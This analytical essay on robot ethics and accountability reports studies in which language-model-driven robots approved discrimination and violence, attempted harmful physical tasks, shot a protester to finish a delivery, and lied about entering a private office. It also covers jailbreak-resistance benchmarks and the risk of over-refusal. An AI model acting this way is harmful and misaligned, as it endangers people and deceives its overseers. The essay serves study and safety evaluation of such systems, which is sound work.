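In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues asked several language models how a robot should treat different people and whether it should carry out various harmful tasks. Every model failed these tests. Some answers marked people described as "gypsy" or "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as European or able-bodied. One model suggested that a robot should show disgust towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

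The models also approved tasks that would be wrong whoever the victim was. They accepted instructions for a robot to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. One accepted a robot waving a kitchen knife at office workers to intimidate them, and another approved stealing credit card information. Hundt and his colleagues tested written answers from models that newer ones have since replaced, so the results do not measure how often a current robot would do these things. They do show that a safety test confined to collisions and sharp objects would be too narrow, because a robot can discriminate without touching anyone.

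凤凰网's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes RoboHarm, a test published in September 2026 by Robocurve, an independent evaluation group. Robocurve gave three models control of a real two-armed robot and told them to do five harmful things, such as stabbing a baby doll, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, and mixing cleaning products that give off a toxic gas. Each model had 20 trials of each task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 97 of its 100 trials, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 80 and refused 20.

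Fable's 20% refusal rate is less reassuring than it looks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of which came from one model refusing one task. Fable therefore refused one task every time and never refused the other four. The third model, MolmoAct2, never refused but completed only 6% of its trials. It was mostly harmless because it was clumsy, and that protection will disappear as such models improve.

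Downing (2026), in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, reported that the models attempted the tasks without being tricked into it. The stabbing task could be read as harmless, since the target was a doll and a robot that refused to touch a doll with a knife would be useless for some work. The toaster and gas tasks can't be excused this way, because they are dangerous in themselves.

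A model can also do harm without a harmful order, because it misunderstands its surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written questions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing but much worse with the robot, often because they failed to understand their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

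The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates don't predict how often robots would fail in real homes. The difference between what the models write and what they do is still a serious problem for benchmarks that only ask questions. A model may correctly answer that toddlers should not have knives, yet fail to detect that it is holding one or that the person in front of it is a toddler. The lie about the office is a different kind of fault, because better vision would not correct it.

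Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, tested what a model does when something unexpected interrupts its task. They told models to use a simulated robot, which had a gun among its tools, to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot him in 21 of 30 runs and went on with the delivery. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

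Some people would defend shooting the attacker to save the worker, but hardly anyone would defend killing a protester to deliver a package on time. Since the models differ, developers can evidently train or instruct a capable model not to do this, though a delivery company could prevent all of these deaths more simply by not arming the robot. The differences also mean that a buyer can learn little about one model-run robot from the good behaviour of another.

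### Safeguards outside the model

People can sometimes circumvent the moral limits on a robot, so manufacturers should not rely on any single limit. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which predates the company's latest robotics model, compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but several together can stop what one lets through. The semantic layer covers whether the model understands that an action is dangerous, the physical layer covers the machine's movements, and the operational layer covers how people use it.

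Some of these layers are weaker than they may sound. Google DeepMind's models can detect people who enter the robot's working area and are designed to stop, but the company warned that this was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory would still need a conventional barrier or sensor that cuts the power regardless of the model's output.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model of that name on 10 November 2026 as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. On the same day, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a public test of how well robotics systems resist attempts to get round their limits. The company reported 99.5% resistance for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*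 (2026). A hospital thinking of buying a robot should ask for the figure for the model that will control it. It should also ask how many attempts the robot is likely to face, since at 99.5% resistance one attempt in 200 succeeds.

Documentation can also be hard to use when it relies on the documentation of a more general model. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a model that reasons about a robot's surroundings and plans its tasks. Its model card, or safety summary, published in July (Google DeepMind, 2026), refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for known limitations. Many limitations of a general model will carry over to a robot built on it, but a robot can also fail in ways that a model that only writes text cannot, such as misjudging how far it is from someone's hand.

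Limits outside the model are most useful against physical harm. A gripper too weak to break a finger is safe for fingers even if the model misreads the scene. But no limit on force would have stopped Fable from lying about the office, and a robot can film a bathroom without moving.

### When should a robot refuse an order?

Guide dogs learn to disobey an owner who tells them to cross in front of a car, which trainers call intelligent disobedience. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky argues that most AI systems built to cooperate with people are too obedient, and that they should be able to depart from an instruction that is unsafe or defeats its own purpose. She distinguishes levels of agency because disobedience means something different for a machine that makes its own plans than for one that only carries out commands.

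The dog's case is unusually clear because its owner wants to reach the other side alive, and the dog serves that goal by disobeying her. Disobedience is harder to justify when the robot disagrees with the person's goal. When the man with the care robot says he won't take his tablet, he isn't making the kind of mistake the dog's owner made about the car, so a robot that hid his shoes until he took the tablet would be overruling him.

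Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed in 2015 that a robot should check five conditions before it accepts an order: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is able to, whether the task fits its other goals at that moment, whether the person is entitled to ask, and whether doing it would break a norm. In a demonstration, a small robot refused an order to walk off the edge of a table and explained that this was unsafe. It walked after the man giving the order promised to catch it. Giving a reason lets the person correct the robot if it is wrong, but a robot that accepts reassurances also needs a way to judge which ones to believe.

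A robot can also refuse in degrees. If the man asks the care robot to bring a second dose of his heart drug, it could first tell him that he took one at nine. If he insists, it could decline to fetch more and offer to phone the pharmacist. If he gets up to fetch the bottle himself, the robot should not take it from him, except perhaps if he is badly confused, because preventing someone from doing something usually needs more justification than refusing to help.

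An order that threatens other people needs much less debate. A visitor who tells the robot to lock the man in his room has no claim to obedience, and the possible harm is worse than the inconvenience of a wrongful refusal. The opposite holds for an order to open the window on a cold day, so the robot may mention the cold once but should then obey.

A robot can also fail by refusing too much. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) warns that aligning models with human values may impede useful abilities, because the same forceful action can help or harm depending on the context. Breaking down a door is usually a crime, but a rescue robot should do it in a fire. A refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of a robot's judgement unless the test also includes orders it should obey, worded as alarmingly as those it should refuse.

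### One line of code

Some critics object that building moral abilities into robots makes them more dangerous. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used a guessing game with two Nao robots to demonstrate how this could happen. One robot played a human, who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other robot played an assistant that knew the correct button. The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button, and it assumed that the "human" would go wherever it pointed.

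About once a second, the assistant predicted where each of them would end up after every possible action. It then scored each outcome by the distance *d*, in metres, from the wrong button:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Someone who ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away from it scores more than 0.99. The researchers ran three experiments, changing only the line of code that determined whose score counted.

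| Version | What it maximises | If the "human" heads for the wrong button | If the "human" heads for the right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The "human's" score | Points to the right button | Does nothing |
| Competitive | Its own score | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the "human's" score | Does nothing | Points to the wrong button |

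To help a person, a robot must predict what she will do and know what she wants. Anyone who can change the robot's program can use this knowledge to exploit her. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that ethical robots could increase the risk of abuse unless laws govern how people build and use them. They consider making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker.

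The experiments show that the change is easy, at least in a very simple game, but not that the ethical layer creates the danger. A robot needs to predict people's movements to avoid walking into them, and any robot that runs on a large language model already has a great deal of information about what people want and fear. Leaving out the moral rules would not remove that information. Vanderelst and Winfield still favour building ethical robots, and their result is mainly a reason to control who can change the crucial line and to punish those who misuse it.

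### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examine the reasons usually given for building robots that can reason morally: to prevent harm, to win public trust, to stop people from using robots immorally, to reason better about morality than humans do, and to learn about human morality. They find none of these reasons good enough, and argue that companies should stop developing such robots commercially until someone provides better ones.

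Their point about harm is persuasive for many machines. A robot lawnmower needs to stop when it touches a hedgehog, and it can do so without considering what hedgehogs are owed. Calling this "moral reasoning" would suggest that the mower understands more than it does. Public trust is also a poor reason for building moral robots, because people may trust a robot that talks about ethics more than its behaviour justifies.

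Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied in *Making Moral Machines* that there are strong reasons to continue developing moral machines, if developers do so responsibly, because robots are entering social settings where moral skills matter. The care robot example supports their view. Deciding whether to report a refusal to the man's doctor requires weighing health, privacy and autonomy, which a safety sensor cannot do. The robot's designers can settle that question in advance with a rule he has agreed to, but they cannot settle every question that will come up in his home.

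Large models have also changed what the two sides are arguing about. In 2019, a company that did not want its robot to reason morally could leave out the ethical layer. If a company now puts a general-purpose model in charge of a robot, the robot will respond in some way to a protester in the doorway, whether or not anyone intended it to reason about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could fairly answer that the company should use a simpler machine, which is often good advice for delivering packages. But when the job requires a robot to understand people's requests, the company has to choose between better and worse moral responses, even if it calls the product "just a tool."

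### Can a machine judge morally at all?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* that trying to make machines moral rests on a mistake about ethics. He thinks a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, who has to live with what she decides, and not just a puzzle with the same answer for everybody. He also argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. If a nurse who has sat with many dying people tells a man that he will regret refusing to see his son, the man has a reason to listen that he would not have if a robot said the same thing. Sparrow thinks engineers could at best produce a shallow imitation of ethics.

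Sharkey's advice to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence rests on doubts that start from biology. Humans and other mammals care for their young and feel distress when they come to harm, and morality may have grown out of such feelings. A robot has no living body and feels neither pain nor guilt, so it is unclear how it could care about anybody. The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks that morality doesn't require empathy, but he also thinks that moral judgement requires emotions, so his view gives little support to the idea that machines can make moral judgements.

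Both arguments count against calling a robot wise or compassionate. They are weaker arguments against requiring it to behave acceptably because, in Moor's terms, a machine can act according to ethics without acting from ethics. The three models that never shot anyone did not need to feel compassion for the protester to leave him alive. A patient benefits when his robot keeps his secrets, even if the robot doesn't understand what they mean to him.

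Understanding might still matter indirectly. A nurse who cares about a patient will notice that something is wrong even in a situation no rule covers, but a robot that merely imitates her may fail once the situation no longer resembles the examples it learned from. The knife and the toddler suggest that this worry is practical as well as philosophical. Whether it persists has to be tested, and models may become more reliable than an exhausted nurse at some of these tasks.

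Sparrow's argument would still hold after that improvement, because it concerns who is entitled to decide. Suppose the man's doctor says that a new drug might give him another year but would leave him too drowsy to talk with his family. A very reliable robot could explain the drug's effects, check that he has understood them and arrange a call with his son. He may ask what it thinks, and its answer may be useful to him. But it should not start giving him the drug because it has calculated that the extra year is worth more than being able to talk with his family.

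## What must be done once a robot is in use, and who answers for it?

A care robot that respects a man's refusal may stop doing so after a software update from its manufacturer, so careful design cannot guarantee that a robot will conform to moral values throughout its life. Araiza-Illan and colleagues divide that life into five phases and want people to be able to trace every decision and change in each phase to whoever made it.

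| Phase | Who must act | Main duty | Values most at risk with a care robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and manufacture | Designers, developers, integrators | Ask whether anyone should build the robot, make it safe, document it | Safety, dignity |
| Preparation for deployment | Independent inspectors, installers | Test the robot and set it up for the people around it | Safety, privacy |
| Updates | Anyone who may change the hardware or software | Record the change and assess the robot again | Autonomy, privacy |
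| Operation | Operators, carers, users | Watch the robot, stop it when necessary, report problems | Trust, safety |
| Maintenance and scrapping | Manufacturers, repairers, owners | Keep the robot repairable, erase its data, recycle it | Privacy, sustainability |

### Checks before release

Araiza-Illan and colleagues recommend that an independent organisation do at least seven checks before a robot goes into public use. Inspectors would look at the robot and listen to it, both switched off and running. They would test it in normal and abnormal conditions and compare its measurements with the specified limits. They would also review the circuit diagrams, software, risk assessment and other documents.

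These checks are good for finding a loose wire or a weak brake. They will find a moral fault, such as nagging, only if somebody has written a test for it, because such faults don't appear in a circuit diagram. Inspectors of the medicine robot should therefore also run its designers' tests for privacy and autonomy, such as having 50 people refuse a tablet in their own words. The abnormal conditions should include a refusal while a visitor is listening and a missed dose while the internet is down.

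Some of the preparation can only happen in the man's home. The installer enters the list of people the robot may contact, and a manufacturer cannot know that he copied the daughter's number from an old hospital form. The installer should ask the man whom to include and show him how to change the list.

### What different people need to know

IEEE 7001, a standard that appeared in 2021, deals with what people can find out about a robot or other autonomous system. According to IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, it sets five levels of transparency for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and experts who advise in legal proceedings. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explained the draft version, which included these levels for robots:

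| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive or simulated manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in a standard format, with the robot's main decisions |
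| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Under the draft, companies were to decide how much transparency each robot needed by assessing its ethical risks, for example with BS 8611. A hospital vacuum cleaner with a few simple behaviours can do without the "what would you do if…?" function.

A man whose robot helps him with his medicine could ask what it would do if he forgot a dose, learn that it would call his doctor, and object before he had missed one. If he asked again after an update and got a different answer, he would know that something had changed.

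In 2021, such functions were beyond the state of the art. A language model can now answer such questions fluently, but the draft also required the information to be honest. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that models which answer well in writing can behave much worse when they control a robot, so inspectors should compare the robot's answers with its behaviour.

Transparency can also conflict with privacy. A visitor who asks why the robot phoned the doctor should not learn that the man refused his heart medication.

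A buyer learns very little from a claim that a robot "complies" with the standard. Under the draft, a robot complied if it reached level 1 for a single audience, so one with a user manual and no recorder could qualify. Winfield and colleagues themselves call such a bare claim misleading. A buyer should ask which level the robot reaches for each audience.

### Assessing a robot again after an update

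Araiza-Illan and colleagues want designers to decide in advance whether only the manufacturer may change a robot after its release, or whether other firms and the owner may too. They point out that over-the-air software updates can significantly change how a car drives. They also want people to be able to verify changes to remote software, which matters more now that many robots depend on a large AI model on somebody else's servers. If the provider replaces the model, the robot may behave differently even though nobody has touched it. In the experiment by Kezin and colleagues, some models shot a protester to deliver a package and others never did, so replacing one capable model with another is a significant change.

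A company can't repeat its whole assessment each time it corrects a spelling mistake, so it would be reasonable to match the amount of testing to what the update could affect. If an update changes what the robot tells people, or whom it tells, the company should reassess the ethical hazards and get the user's consent. If the update installs a new model, the company should repeat all the behavioural tests, because nobody can tell by inspecting a neural network what else has changed. Much of this work takes little effort once the tests exist, as is already the case with the contact list test.

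Security updates are harder, since waiting for an elderly man's consent may leave his robot open to hackers. A manufacturer has good reason to install these updates at once, but it should keep them separate from new features so that he doesn't have to accept a change in what the robot reports to keep hackers out.

### Stopping the robot or taking over

People need a way to stop a robot while it is working, but cutting the power is not always safe. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident with a powered suit that helps its wearer lift heavy boxes. In the story, the suit stops responding while a warehouse worker is lifting, and he cannot raise his hands to protect his face from the falling box. The volunteers who investigated recommended a mechanism that would keep the suit from freezing under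 load if the power failed.

The medicine robot is safe when it stands still, but its owner may rely on it to call for help if he falls. Its stop button should therefore halt the wheels but leave the fall alarm on, or make it obvious that the alarm is off.

For a person to take over in time, the robot also has to detect that it is in trouble. Araiza-Illan and colleagues compare two systems that tell a vehicle where it is. One works 99% of the time but never detects its own failures, so the vehicle is lost without warning 1% of the time. The other works only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its failures, so the vehicle is lost without warning about 0.1% of the time. The second system is safer if the vehicle can stop safely or get help whenever the system detects a failure, which is nearly 10% of the time.

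Robots in use will often have no staff nearby to oversee them. For *Responsible Service Robots*, a study of city robots in Brussels, van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues (2025) held three workshops in October 2024 with 40 participants from the civil service, industry and universities. They warn that it is unclear how humans should oversee a robot that welcomes visitors in a city centre with no technical staff nearby. A large stop button would let frightened passers-by halt the robot, but people could also press it out of boredom, and participants raised vandalism several times. A remote operator could tell fear from boredom, but only by watching the square through the robot's cameras, and participants were also worried about surveillance.

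### Do people notice when a robot is wrong?

People who trust a robot too much may not think to press its stop button. The best-known evidence of such overtrust comes from *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, which Paul Robinette and colleagues presented in 2016. Volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The team then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the volunteers had entered through.

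*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a Georgia Tech Research Institute study of 42 volunteers, reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed a robot, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Some followed it even when it directed them towards a dark room with furniture in the way.

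This striking result doesn't prove that people trust robots blindly. A robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting might still be able to find the exits, and volunteers may assume that a university wouldn't put them in real danger. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes a study in which people followed a robot partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in an experiment. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) mentions simulations in which people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Still, the risk is serious enough that *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) favours robots that keep out of people's way in an evacuation over robots that lead it.

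A later experiment, reported in *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the case of the medicine robot. In it, 176 people watched a video in which a family's healthcare robot says it is four o'clock and time for a tablet, but the user remembers that the tablet is due at five. Asked what they would do as the user, 113 said they would take it at the robot's time and 53 at the remembered time. In some versions, the robot explained that the schedule had been changed through the family's shared account on an iPad. About 35% of those who heard an explanation thought somebody else had most probably altered the robot's information, compared with 5% of the others. But the explanation made no significant difference to what people decided. Of those who chose one of the two times, 63% followed the robot with an explanation and 73% without one.

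Following the robot may have been reasonable, because a written schedule is often more reliable than memory and many drugs can safely be taken an hour early. But designers should worry that people can suspect interference and take the tablet anyway. Wang and colleagues mention domestic abuse as one setting where somebody might maliciously change a robot's information. An explanation is not enough to protect against that, so the man also needs control over who can alter his schedule. When he and the robot disagree about a dangerous drug, the robot should put him through to a pharmacist.

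*Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* describes a study in which older adults trusted a robot significantly less after it made a medication error, however warm its manner was. By contrast, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people reversed simulated decisions about whom to kill when a robot disagreed with them at random. They were judging images that were hard to make out. Perhaps people stop trusting a robot when they can see its mistake, and defer to it when they are unsure themselves. If so, users will be worst at catching a robot's errors when they most need help, and carers or engineers will have to look for those errors.

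### A life-cycle framework meets its users

Methods that cover a robot's whole life cycle have seldom been tested with people who use the resulting robot. *From Framework to Reliable Practice* (Oruma, Colomo-Palacios and Gkioulos, 2025) describes a pilot of one such method, SecuRoPS, on an Ari robot that worked as a receptionist at a Norwegian university college. The framework has 14 phases, from assessing whether anyone needs the robot to drawing lessons afterwards. The researchers covered the robot's cameras, let visitors choose whether to enter a name and e-mail address, kept those entries on the robot and deleted them on request.

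Thirty-five people, mostly staff and students, tried the robot and filled in a questionnaire. About 80% gave it a positive rating for physical safety and 90% for compliance with data-protection law, but only 61% for accessibility. Participants pointed out that the screen was at a difficult height for wheelchair users and that the robot had no speech input or sign language.

The high ratings are weak evidence that the robot was safe or secure. It never moved, so it had little opportunity to hurt anyone, and visitors cannot see whether a firewall works. A researcher greeted each participant, which may also have made them more polite in their ratings. The complaints about accessibility are more informative, because the team had considered accessibility when it planned the robot and people still had problems using it. Oruma and colleagues recorded the suggestions for future versions. The pilot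 therefore shows that users can find faults that planners miss, but it does not yet show that the framework gets those faults corrected.

### The ethical black box

When a robot harms someone, investigators need to know what it sensed and did. In 2017 Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for it. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. One record must contain the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, which would serve part of the purpose of the EPSRC group's register. Other records can hold sensor readings, movements,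 camera images, sound, and a code for each decision with the reason for it.

The draft makes nearly all of this operational data optional, including the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. A recorder could therefore meet the standard without helping investigators answer a moral question. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) goes further and asks for a record of the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, so that investigators can find out why it made a wrong decision. This is practical for a governor that checks actions against a list, but much harder for a large neural network, because the model's stated reason for a decision may not be what caused it.

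Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, imagine how an inquiry would use the recorder. Rose, an elderly woman, lives with a robot that brings her drinks and reminds her to take her medicine. She climbs on a chair, falls, and lies on the kitchen floor until a neighbour finds her. The robot should have called for help but didn't. Investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, a paramedic and the cleaner, among others, and then read the recorder. It shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub linking the devices in her flat, and that its camera data were faulty. It also shows that the robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, a request Rose probably did not understand. The cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, as the retirement complex required, and this had almost certainly damaged its sensors.

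The investigators then draw a graph of causes. For each suspected cause, they ask whether the later event would still have happened without it. Rose would have fallen even if she had owned no robot, so the robot did not cause the fall. Better sensors alone would not have brought help, because every alarm, including the one on the bracelet she had forgotten to put on, depended on the hub. The investigators therefore put a backup connection through the mobile network first among their recommendations and advice to the cleaner last.

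Rose's case is invented, so the recorder contains what the investigators need. The staged accident with the lifting suit was a better test, because the suit had a working recorder and the investigators did not know the story beforehand. All the readings dropped to zero when the worker fell, which showed that the suit had lost power. But a fault had kept the recorder from capturing his muscle signals, and the investigators could not tell whether he had pushed a colleague earlier that day.

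Winfield and colleagues model robot accident investigation on air-accident investigation. Air-accident investigators try to prevent the next accident, and nobody may use the information they collect to punish individuals or pursue legal claims, so witnesses can speak openly. Under this model, someone other than the investigators would have to decide who deserves blame for a robot accident.

### Repair, resale and scrapping

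Araiza-Illan and colleagues want designers to plan for the end of a robot's life from the start, using parts that people can repair, exchange or recycle. A robot with a short life might be made partly of cardboard. They also hope for a market in second-hand robots, which would save materials but create a privacy problem. A used medicine robot could contain a map of a man's flat, his prescriptions, recordings of his voice and a list of the times he said no. If its black box deletes old records only to make room for new ones, the latest records will remain for as long as the robot is unused.

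Deleting data on request worked for the receptionist robot, but a care robot's owner may have died or may not know what it stores. Whoever takes the robot back should therefore erase all its data by default, including the recorder's data and any copies on a server. The exception is during an open inquiry, when an independent body should keep a sealed copy of the relevant records, because a company could otherwise destroy evidence against itself by wiping the recorder after an accident.

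Somebody also has to take over the robot's work when it stops working. If the manufacturer shuts down the servers that a medicine robot depends on, its user loses reminders he may no longer be able to manage without. He needs enough notice for a nurse or another device to take over the reminders.

### Can a robot do harm that is nobody's fault?

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. We usually blame people only for what they could foresee and control. Marc Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), recalls Matthias's example of a lift that learns how to shorten waiting times. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that it will eventually perform well, but can't predict or control what it will do in a given situation. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that if such a weapon chooses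 a wrong target, the programmer did not control the choice, the commander could not predict it, and the machine cannot be meaningfully punished. He concluded that nobody should use such weapons.

Suppose the man with the medicine robot has agreed that it may report a dangerous missed dose to his doctor and nobody else. One night the manufacturer installs a new model meant to write more helpful messages. The next day he refuses a tablet, and the robot tells his daughter. Nobody programmed it to do so. The model had inferred from kitchen conversations that she looks after him.

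Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four different responsibility gaps, and this message could involve all of them:

| Gap | What is missing | After the message to the daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Nobody intended the message or expected it |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain their part in what happened to those affected | The engineers cannot tell the man why the robot wrote to her |
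| Public accountability | An institution that can explain itself to the public | The city that lent him the robot cannot answer a councillor's questions |
| Active responsibility | Anyone who knows about a duty to prevent the harm and is able and willing to carry it out | Nobody had the job of checking whom the new model would contact |

The distinction is useful because the gaps have different remedies. A recorder that logs reasons would help the engineers and the city explain themselves. A named person who must approve every update would fill the gap in active responsibility. Giving somebody that job also makes it easier to say who is to blame, because investigators can ask whether she did it properly.

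Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller answered Sparrow in 2016 by comparing robots with other products of engineering. Somebody decides how often a bridge or a brake may fail, and engineers must build to that standard. If a robot fails more often than the standard allows, the people who built or approved it are responsible. If it stays within the standard, a particular failure may be nobody's fault, but people still answer for having accepted the risk. Simpson and Müller think that the central moral question is whether the risk is fairly distributed, and that the public has a duty to regulate how companies design and make such machines.

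Their argument was about war, but it applies well to the message. Suppose the manufacturer tolerates one wrong recipient in every 10,000 messages. If 20,000 robots each send one message a week, about two a week will go to the wrong person. The manufacturer cannot plead ignorance, because it can foresee that somebody's secret will get out, even if it cannot foresee whose. The risk also looks unfairly distributed. The daughter gains some reassurance and the company gains a selling point, while the man risks exposure and never had the chance to decline the new feature.

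Champagne criticises the philosopher Peter Königs's similar view that negligent, reckless or malicious manufacturers remain blameworthy however autonomous their robots are, and that any remaining gaps in responsibility are not much of a problem. Champagne replies that nobody can foresee what a truly autonomous robot will do, and that a gap in responsibility is a problem by definition. He may be right about the definition, but his argument relies on a strict sense of autonomy, close to free will. The medicine robot is autonomous only in the engineer's sense of working without help, and its maker can run it 10,000 times and count the wrong messages. Champagne's practical advice, which doesn't depend on this dispute, is that companies should publicly accept, before they release a robot, that they will face real consequences for what it does.

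Who answers for the message therefore depends on what people did before it was sent. If the company installed the new model without repeating the test with the contact list, the manager who approved the release is to blame, and claiming a responsibility gap would only be an excuse. If the engineers tested it thoroughly and found nothing, it would be harsh to blame them, but the company still owes the man an explanation, an apology and the old settings. If the daughter added herself through a shared account, she is responsible, and the designers who let her do so may be too. The need to tell these cases apart is a good reason to require the log to record decisions and changes of settings.

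Without such a log, the blame may fall on whoever was nearest. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for accidents they did not fully control. A visiting nurse who tapped "accept" on a screen full of small print could easily be blamed in this way.

The man might also ask the robot itself. Kropf argues in *Should Care Robots Answer?* that people may be entitled to demand explanations from care robots, which can be answerable in this limited sense without being accountable as humans are. An accurate explanation, for example that the update had changed how the robot chooses recipients, would help him decide whether to keep it. He would still need to talk to somebody at the company, who can withdraw the update and, if liability law requires it, arrange to compensate him.

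## Are some robots unacceptable however they are designed?

Critics of autonomous weapons think that no design would make them acceptable, because it is wrong to leave the decision to kill to a machine. Critics of companion robots say something similar about machines that comfort lonely people by seeming to care for them. If either group is right, the requirement that robots conform to human moral values forbids the robots it objects to, even if engineers test every update and fit a recorder.

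### Could a machine fight more lawfully than a soldier?

The UN defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Ronald Arkin, the designer of the ethical governor, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that such machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he did not expect them to be perfect. For the human record, he cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and about 10% admitted mistreating them.

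Arkin gave several reasons for expecting better from a machine:

- It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure.
- It feels no fear or anger, and wants no revenge for a dead friend.
- It need not explain away evidence that contradicts its expectations, as people under stress do. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes took an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed 290 people.
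- It could report abuses by the soldiers it works with.

The argument that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself is the most persuasive, because it does not depend on the machine having good judgement. But it supports remote-controlled robots just as well, since a distant operator has no need to shoot first either. Autonomy helps mainly when an enemy jams the radio link or events move too fast for a person, and in those conditions nobody can call the weapon off. A bad update could also produce the same misjudgement in a thousand robots, whereas a soldier's misjudgement is his own.

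A machine that makes fewer mistakes per attack than soldiers do could still kill more civilians overall. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill five civilians in every 100 attacks and a machine would kill two. An army that makes 100 attacks a month would save three lives a month by switching. But the army may attack more often when it can lose robots instead of soldiers. Above 250 attacks a month, the machines would kill more civilians than the soldiers did.

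Vincent Müller disputed this kind of worry in his 2016 chapter *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*. He expected the weapons to reduce suffering overall and doubted that they would make war more likely, especially compared with the remote-controlled weapons that armies already have. He may be right that replacing soldiers with drones mattered more than making the drones autonomous will. Still, autonomy removes one of the remaining limits on drone warfare, the number of trained operators.

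Arkin has supported a moratorium until the machines demonstrably do better than soldiers, but not a permanent ban. If they do, he thinks there may be a moral duty to use them.

### Does it matter that a machine cannot grasp what killing is?

The objection from dignity does not depend on how many mistakes the machine makes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, pressed it in 2013, and others have developed it since. It goes roughly like this:

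1. Respect for a person's dignity requires that nobody kill him unless a human being has considered whether he must die.
2. A machine can match a man to a category of target but cannot grasp what a life is or what it means to end one.
3. When a machine selects and kills him, therefore, nobody who understands the act has considered it.
4. So the killing wrongs him, even if he was a lawful target and the machine worked perfectly.

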